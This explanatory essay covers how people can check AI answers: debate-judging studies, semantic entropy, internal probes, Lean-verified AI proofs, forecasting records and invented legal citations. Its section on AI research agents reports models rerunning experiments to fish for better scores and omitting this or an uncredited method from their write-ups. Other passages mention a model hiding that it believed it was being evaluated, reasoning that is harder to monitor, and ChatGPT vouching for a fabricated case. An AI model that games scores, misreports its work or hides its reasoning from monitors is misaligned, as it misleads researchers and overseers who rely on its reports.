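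In a 2025 preprint of the study, de Wynter and Yuan describe 51 informal debates, 38 between a person and a model and 13 between models. The people chose their own topics, such as whether cats are better than dogs. Some debated ChatGPT, and others debated GPT-4 Turbo with a set of debating rules. Of those who debated GPT-4 Turbo, 11% said they had changed their minds.

Fifteen other people listened to the debates, which the researchers had converted to speech so that good typing would not give the models an advantage. The five listeners who didn't know AI was involved changed their position 62% of the time, compared with about 34% for the ten who knew. These rates are rough because the groups were small.

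Five professional annotators and four models then read the transcripts and assessed whether each argument had reasons behind it, whether the reasons were relevant, how strong the argument was and who had won. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators agreed with each other about the arguments at 0.86, but no model averaged more than about 0.3 with the annotators. GPT-4o did best, reaching 0.6 on whether the reasons were consistent and relevant. The models often reported that an argument had no reasons when the annotators had found some.

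The models' scores were also inconsistent with the winners they named. People named the debater they had given the most points as the winner 73% of the time. The models did so 55% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 35% of the time.

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* found a similar gap by scoring the debaters themselves. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) ran 192 debates about government policy among 13 computer science students and nine versions of three models (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium). People who compared excerpts ranked all nine versions above every student. When the researchers instead ranked the debaters by wins under formal rules, the models did much worse and the students were competitive.

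Under those rules, though, a debater loses only by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing its own. A stubborn debater can't lose, however bad its arguments, and a model trained to be agreeable may give in too easily. The ranking may therefore partly measure stubbornness.

Failing such tests probably does not show that a system is ignorant of the answer. The four models that assessed the transcripts in de Wynter and Yuan's study had not taken part in the debates, so the study did not show any model arguing well and then misjudging its own argument. The question of whether cats are better than dogs also has no correct answer. Labelling premises is a separate skill, and a good doctor might do it badly but still give the right diagnosis, just as Polanyi's cyclist can ride without being able to explain how.

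A model that disagrees with people isn't always wrong. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgements of whether an argument would change someone's mind with whether it had changed real people's minds, and found only slight agreement. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and less to novelty and emotional engagement. Such a model predicts people's reactions poorly, but it may still reason well. In de Wynter and Yuan's study, the annotators' agreement with one another on who had won was only 0.41.

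*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) gives a more favourable picture of models' comprehension. Models ranked the arguments in a debate without being told which ones attacked or supported others. Their rankings partly matched those of a formal theory of argument, but their success depended heavily on the debate's length and the order of the arguments. The effect of order is more worrying, because reordering the arguments doesn't change which ones support each other.

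These results are a good reason not to let such models grade arguments unsupervised, but they are little evidence of whether a model's answer to a factual question is right. It would be more useful to ask the system what its own answer depends on. GPT-5.6 Sol's answer about the shell depends on the fragments landing together. A system that couldn't identify this assumption would not know the answer in the demanding sense, even if the fragments did land together and the answer was correct.

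### Asking the same question again

A user can also ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Someone who is making up a date will probably give a different one next time. Language models choose their words partly at random, so asking the same model again can also produce a different answer.

Comparing the answers word by word would not work, because "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" differ in wording but not in meaning. Semantic entropy, a measure that researchers introduced in 2023 and 2024, solves this by first sorting the answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which another model usually decides. As *SEReDeEP* (2025) sets out, the score is then

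−Σ p(C) log p(C),

where p(C) is the share of answers in group C and the sum runs over all the groups.

Suppose a tester asks a model ten times for the capital of Australia. Six answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. With natural logarithms, the three groups contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, for a total of 0.90. Other results would give these scores:

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
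|---|---|
| Ten mean Canberra | 0 |
| Nine mean Canberra, one Sydney | 0.33 |
| Six mean Canberra, three Sydney, one Melbourne | 0.90 |
| Ten different cities | 2.30 |
| Ten mean Sydney | 0 |

Without the sorting, ten different ways of writing "Canberra" would score 2.30, as if the model had named ten different cities.

The test fails in the last row, where the model gives the same wrong answer every time and so gets the same score as a model that is always right. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes semantic entropy as a way to detect confabulation, in which a model makes something up. But a model can also be wrong because it has learned a common misconception or always makes the same oversight. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same wrong answer about the exploding shell in all four attempts, so its semantic entropy was 0.

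How much a judge learns from agreement therefore depends on what kind of mistakes the model makes. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Its answers vary on 10 of those 80 and on 15 of the 20 it gets wrong. A judge who rejects every varying answer keeps 70 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so 93% of them are correct, and the likelihood ratio for a consistent answer is 3.5. If the answers vary on only 5 of the 20 wrong ones, she keeps 70 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so 82% are correct, only slightly more than the 80% she started with.

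*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts the measure to a single claim in a longer text. It takes 25 other responses to the same prompt and sorts them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. This helps with long answers, where most statements may be correct and one made up. But the score depends only on what the model tends to write, so it can't reveal an error that appears in every response.

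Drawing so many answers also takes a lot of computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) proposes estimating the semantic entropy from the model's internal activity as it processes the question once. This was less accurate than methods that use about ten times as much computation, but it is light enough that a developer could run it on every answer.

Rewording the question is a harder test than repeating it, because an answer that depends on particular wording may change when the wording does. Rewording would catch the model that named Berlin as Germany's capital in one sentence and Hamburg in a paraphrase. But a model with a misconception will usually give the same wrong answer to the reworded question.

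A tester can also ask the model to argue that its answer is wrong. If it does so just as well, its first explanation was weak evidence that the answer was right. But the result is also weak evidence of what the model knows, since a good lawyer who knows the facts of a case can still argue either side. A more informative test is to suggest a wrong answer and see whether the model goes along with it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes did on cosine problems.

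The easiest way to expose a steady error is to change the problem so that the right answer changes too. Repeating the question about the shell would not expose the error, but asking where the second half lands if the first half hits the ground two seconds earlier might show that the model gives the same answer whatever the timing. This takes more skill than repeating a question, because the questioner has to guess which assumption might be wrong.

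### Correct answers that a model does not give

A model's probabilities and internal activity may contain information that its text leaves out. Steyvers and colleagues found this when they compared the probabilities with readers' confidence. Gekhman and colleagues turned the idea into a definition of knowledge, and their classifier sometimes picked out answers that the models never gave.

One test starts with a question and a list of plausible answers, some right and some wrong. It pairs every right answer with every wrong one and measures the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. A share of 1 means that the model knows the fact perfectly by that scoring method. The test avoids judging a model by a single response, which may depend on luck or on how the software picks words.

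One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The answer is Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The researchers scored the candidate answers in several ways, including the three in the table. They measured how likely Gemma 2 was to write each answer, measured the probability it gave to "True" when shown each answer, and used their classifier, a type called a probe.

| Candidate answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
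|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines (wrong) | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis (wrong) | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

A user would almost certainly have read that BMW makes it. Yet a probe using the model's internal activity ranked both right answers above all the wrong ones. The researchers kept the test facts out of the probe's training, so it had not simply learned this fact there.

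Across three models and four kinds of fact, the probe scored 40% higher on average than the best method that used only the models' probabilities. The difference ranged from 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma 2. Asking the model whether an answer was true always worked better than measuring how likely the model was to write it, so these models were better at recognising correct answers than at producing them. This is one reason to show a chatbot its own answer in a new conversation and ask whether the answer is right.

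The unstated knowledge was hard to use in practice. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time. When the researchers drew 1,000 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one, accuracy rose to only 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates, but the models often failed to produce it.

The Volvo example also shows why ranking answers well is not enough to count as knowing. The probe gave its top-ranked answer a probability of 0.465 and the other right answer 0.080. A user who showed it one answer at a time and rejected anything below 0.5 would have rejected all six. In the terms used for judges, the probe discriminated perfectly between these answers but was badly calibrated.

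Gekhman and colleagues also point out that a probe that only classifies single statements may just detect that the model is unsure, and a model can be unsure of a wrong answer without knowing the right one. Their own ranking test is less open to this objection, since the right answer has to rank above every wrong one. But they studied only facts about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. A probe also has to be trained on examples with known answers, and it may learn a signal that works for record labels but fails for physics. Most people who use a commercial chatbot can't see its internal activity.

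### Reading internal activity as text

A probe tests for one thing that the researcher has chosen in advance, while newer tools try to describe whatever a model is representing. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description. The other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. The researchers train both copies together, giving a description a higher reward the more closely the rebuilt numbers match the original.

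Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some tests, the descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being evaluated, although it hadn't said so. The researchers found support for this with other methods. A similar technique might show whether a model doubts an answer that it defends confidently.

But a language model also writes the descriptions, so they too can be convincing without being accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret. Rebuilding the numbers from a description does test whether it contains information about them, and the descriptions became more informative during training. But the rebuilding could succeed because of one true detail even if another part of the description is false.

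Other tools list the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation instead of producing fluent sentences. If someone asks for the capital of the country where Mozart was born, such a tool might show "Austria" before the model writes "Vienna". Finding the right intermediate step would be some evidence that the model worked out the answer instead of guessing. In *Circuits Updates* (October 2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey report a version that finds these steps more reliably, but they ask readers to treat the result like preliminary work shared at a lab meeting.

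*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which develops these methods, had mainly worked towards a full understanding of the mechanisms inside models. The team now concentrates more on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding has proved difficult, but turning internal activity into text works well enough that Anthropic bases some of its monitoring on it. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

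One reason for the change is that newer models do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The case for looking inside the model gets stronger as the traces become less informative.

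Even a perfect translation of a model's internal activity would show only what the model represents, which may be false. If GPT-5.6 Sol did not represent when the two fragments would land, a description of that activity would not include the missing assumption either.

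## What has happened where answers could be checked later

Few people can examine a model's internal activity, but sometimes an independent check shows whether its answer was right. Such checks have found AI systems wrong in some cases and right in others. These cases are examples of what can happen, but people tend to write up the striking ones, so they can't be used to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

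### Research papers written by AI agents

The research group Epoch AI had two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, try to invent a better way of training language models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with SDPO, a recent human-invented technique that neither model had seen.

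Both models overstated their results. Sol's method produced 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous assessment, and 15% after the researchers accounted for how much it slowed training and excluded gains that didn't come from the method. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

The models had inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs until one came out well. If a useless method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level, and the best of twenty almost 1.9 points. The transcripts show that both models knew the reruns would make their scores misleading. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing them "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

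The write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or that the main ideas already existed. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue. A specialist might have recognised the older ideas but could not have learned about Sol's reruns from its write-up. The researchers found the reruns because they had the transcripts.

GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included descriptions of SDPO, got the highest score by rebuilding part of that method. Its account never mentioned SDPO, although Astra had searched for that name in the code it was given. A reader of the account would have thought Astra invented a method that it had mostly reproduced from its training data.

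In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central question from each of two unpublished papers and gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days to answer it. One agent studied the personas that language models adopt. The other had to design a detector that warns when new data differ from the data a model is suited to. An author of each original paper, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. They gave scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both papers.

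Much of the work looked careful. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code that reproduced every result. Kirgis and colleagues searched the logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their conclusions look better.

The reviewers objected to the choice of experiments and to the conclusions the agents drew from them. When six hand-designed signals failed, the second agent argued that no detector of the required kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. David Africa, who reviewed the other, thought the agent had hand-picked its main personality traits and that one of its measures might be circular. A less expert reader could have confirmed every number in the papers and still missed these faults. For example, recognizing that six failures prove little requires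 knowing what else the second agent could have tried.

The agents also consulted AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults but listed them among numerous minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, which a lay reader might take for scientific caution. The most lenient AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance, but both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether it can tell good papers from bad or just rejects everything.

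The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample, although another run with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

The agents in this study dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them, while the models in Epoch AI's study inflated theirs. One possible reason is that Epoch AI's models had a score to raise, and repeating a run is an easy way to raise one. The studies also used different models and instructions, so comparing them can't show whether the score explains the difference.

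### Proofs that need no persuasion

Mathematicians can sometimes avoid judging an explanation. The proof assistant Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so good writing has no effect on the result. Lean would check all the steps in a 1,000-step proof, whereas a judge with time to check only 20 would probably miss a single flaw.

One recent example concerns polytopes, shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. In 1957 Warren Hirsch suggested that a path of at most n − d edges connects any two corners, where n is the number of sides and d the number of dimensions. A cube has six sides and three dimensions, and three edges are enough to reach the opposite corner. Francisco Santos disproved the conjecture in 2010 with a shape that needed about 5% more edges than Hirsch's limit. This left open the weaker polynomial Hirsch conjecture,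 which says that some fixed polynomial in n and d always limits the number of edges needed.

In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls running an online collaboration in 2010 that tried to settle the conjecture. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a disproof found by one of its models. The paper is 57 pages long and comes with a Lean proof, according to *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026).

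Huiberts, a specialist in this area, writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that she had not looked at the argument. The explanation therefore contributed nothing to her belief in the result, which she based on the certificate: "I see they have a Lean certificate so I believe the claim." She says most researchers in the field would not have bet on either outcome, so her prior was probably not far from 50%. If only one false claim in 100 came with a certificate like this, the certificate would raise that probability to 99%.

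A proof can also be correct but terribly explained, the reverse of GPT-5.6 Sol's argument about the exploding shell, which read well but was wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems, along with a Lean certificate. Aaronson (2026) quotes the first impressions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, with irrelevant citations and a "completely new bizarre code" at its centre. She had to ask a model to put together one basic claim from pieces scattered across the paper. An expert who judged the proof by its exposition might have rejected it.

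A November paper by the mathematicians Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song gives a faster method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects every point in a network with the lowest total weight. In a statement that Aaronson quotes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, they say that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas, and that they first verified these, then simplified and clarified the treatment.

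The explanation in that paper was written by people who worked through the argument and put their names to it. Schwitzgebel wants authors to take this kind of responsibility, though here the ideas came from a machine. Lean gives stronger evidence that a theorem is true, but a reader who wants to know why it is true, or whether the method would work on another problem, may learn more from the rewritten version.

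### What a formal check leaves to people

Lean can check that a proof establishes the formal statement in the file, but not that the statement is what anyone meant. Suppose a company wants a proof that its program sorts lists, and the formal statement requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list could be proved correct, because the statement doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input.

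A real but much less serious mismatch arose with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1999. It concerns the puzzle of setting n on-off switches to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, and the hypothesis says that no method can avoid exponential growth. In October 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic each disproved it by finding a method that avoids such growth.

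Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) compares the papers with the Lean files. OpenAI's paper gives a running time of 2 to the power of roughly n log log n / √(log n), but its Lean proof establishes a slower one, with log log n squared. Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, read the formal statement and reports in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it correctly expresses the intended result with the slower running time. Either running time is enough to disprove the hypothesis. Still, a reader who saw "verified in Lean" next to the paper's figure would have believed the faster running time because of a proof that establishes only the slower one.

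Anthropic's Lean proof covers the main theorem in its paper. Lean checked the proof's steps, although Novaknown's title may suggest that only copies of the model vouched for them. The copies' agreement matters instead for whether the formal statement matches the printed one. Anthropic acknowledges that no machine checks this, and it kept the file short so that a person could. Copies of one model may all misread a definition in the same way, so their agreement adds little evidence, like that of Goldman's blind followers.

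Outsiders also found that both Lean proofs counted steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers gave times for an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, who was replicating the results with Claude's help, reported in November that he had closed this gap with further computer checks. But he notes that no theorem shows that the formal definition of the hypothesis matches the textbook one, so this is still a matter of interpretation.

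A formal check also can't show that a result is new. Live in the Future (2026), a technology site, reports that an OpenAI executive announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Within days Thomas Bloom, who runs a database of these problems, pointed out that the model had found solutions already in the literature. Those solutions could all have passed Lean, and exposing the mistake took someone who knew the literature. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. This time, OpenAI announced the result after outside mathematicians, including Bloom, had checked the proof and written a companion paper explaining it.

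People also have to work out what a theorem means in practice. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's method for the switch puzzle tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Someone who heard only that AI had found a faster algorithm might expect faster software.

Huiberts similarly writes that the Hirsch result has little practical relevance, because real programs use tricks that the theorem ignores. She adds that the smallest polytope in the construction has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions, but says she got this number from "the robot". Faisal's article attributes the number to Huiberts without mentioning where she got it. Unlike the theorem, the number had no certificate, but readers of the article would have seen both presented as backed by a mathematician.

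### Forecasts and their scores

A forecaster can earn trust without explaining her forecasts. She gives a probability for an event, and once the outcome is known, a scoring rule gives her a better score the higher the probability she gave to what happened. Goldman thought even a novice could use this kind of track record.

AI systems can build such records too. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests in which people and bots give probabilities for the same real events, and compares teams of bots with teams of professional forecasters. The professionals were clearly ahead in early 2025, but today's best models are much better than the ones used then.

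A useful track record requires many forecasts. Suppose a system assigns a 90% probability to every event it predicts, but only 70% of those events happen. It still has a 15% chance of getting at least nine out of ten forecasts right, which would match or exceed its stated confidence. The chance falls to about 4% for at least 18 out of 20, and about 0.07% for at least 45 out of 50. These figures assume that the events are independent. Fifty forecasts about one election provide much less evidence than fifty about unrelated events, because a single surprise could make most of them wrong.

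Contests also need questions that have a clear answer fairly soon. They can score a system's prediction of whether a central bank will raise interest rates by March, but not its explanation of whether last year's rise caused a recession, because nobody can observe the same year without the rise. Much of the advice people want can't be scored for the same reason. A patient who has an operation on a chatbot's advice never learns how she would have done without surgery, and a company that drops a product never sees how it would have sold. Forecasts about the distant future will get a score, but too late to help anyone decide whether to believe them now.

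A good forecasting record gives some reason to trust a system on questions whose answers nobody ever finds out, since similar skills may be involved. But the record can't show whether those skills carry over. Users may also fail to notice if they don't, since in Jones and colleagues' experiments people learned to distrust a bad adviser only when they found out the correct answers.

### Invented cases in court

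Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, which anyone with access to a legal database can look up in a minute or two. In 2023, in the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for a passenger suing an airline filed a brief that cited several decisions ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, and the judge ordered the passenger's lawyers to produce copies.

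One of the passenger's lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions it had made up was real. ChatGPT told him that it was and that he could find it in the standard databases. The lawyers submitted ChatGPT's text of the decision to the judge as genuine. He described its legal analysis as gibberish and fined them $5,000.

The problem continued after the case became famous. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI systems, and by November 2025 it contained more than 500 cases. That number doesn't measure how often AI systems invent citations, because a case enters the database only if somebody noticed the problem and a court wrote about it. Nobody has counted the filings in which every citation was real or the false ones went unnoticed.

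Before language models, a detailed citation was fairly good evidence that a lawyer had found a real case, because inventing a plausible one took effort and risked the lawyer's career. A model can invent the name, court, date and page number as easily as it can repeat real ones, so these details are no longer much evidence until someone looks them up. Yet in Kim and colleagues' experiment, most participants never clicked any of the links beside the chatbot's answers.

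Looking up a citation shows only that the decision exists. A real decision may not support the point a lawyer cites it for, and a later court may have overruled it. To find that out, someone has to read the decision and know enough law to understand it.
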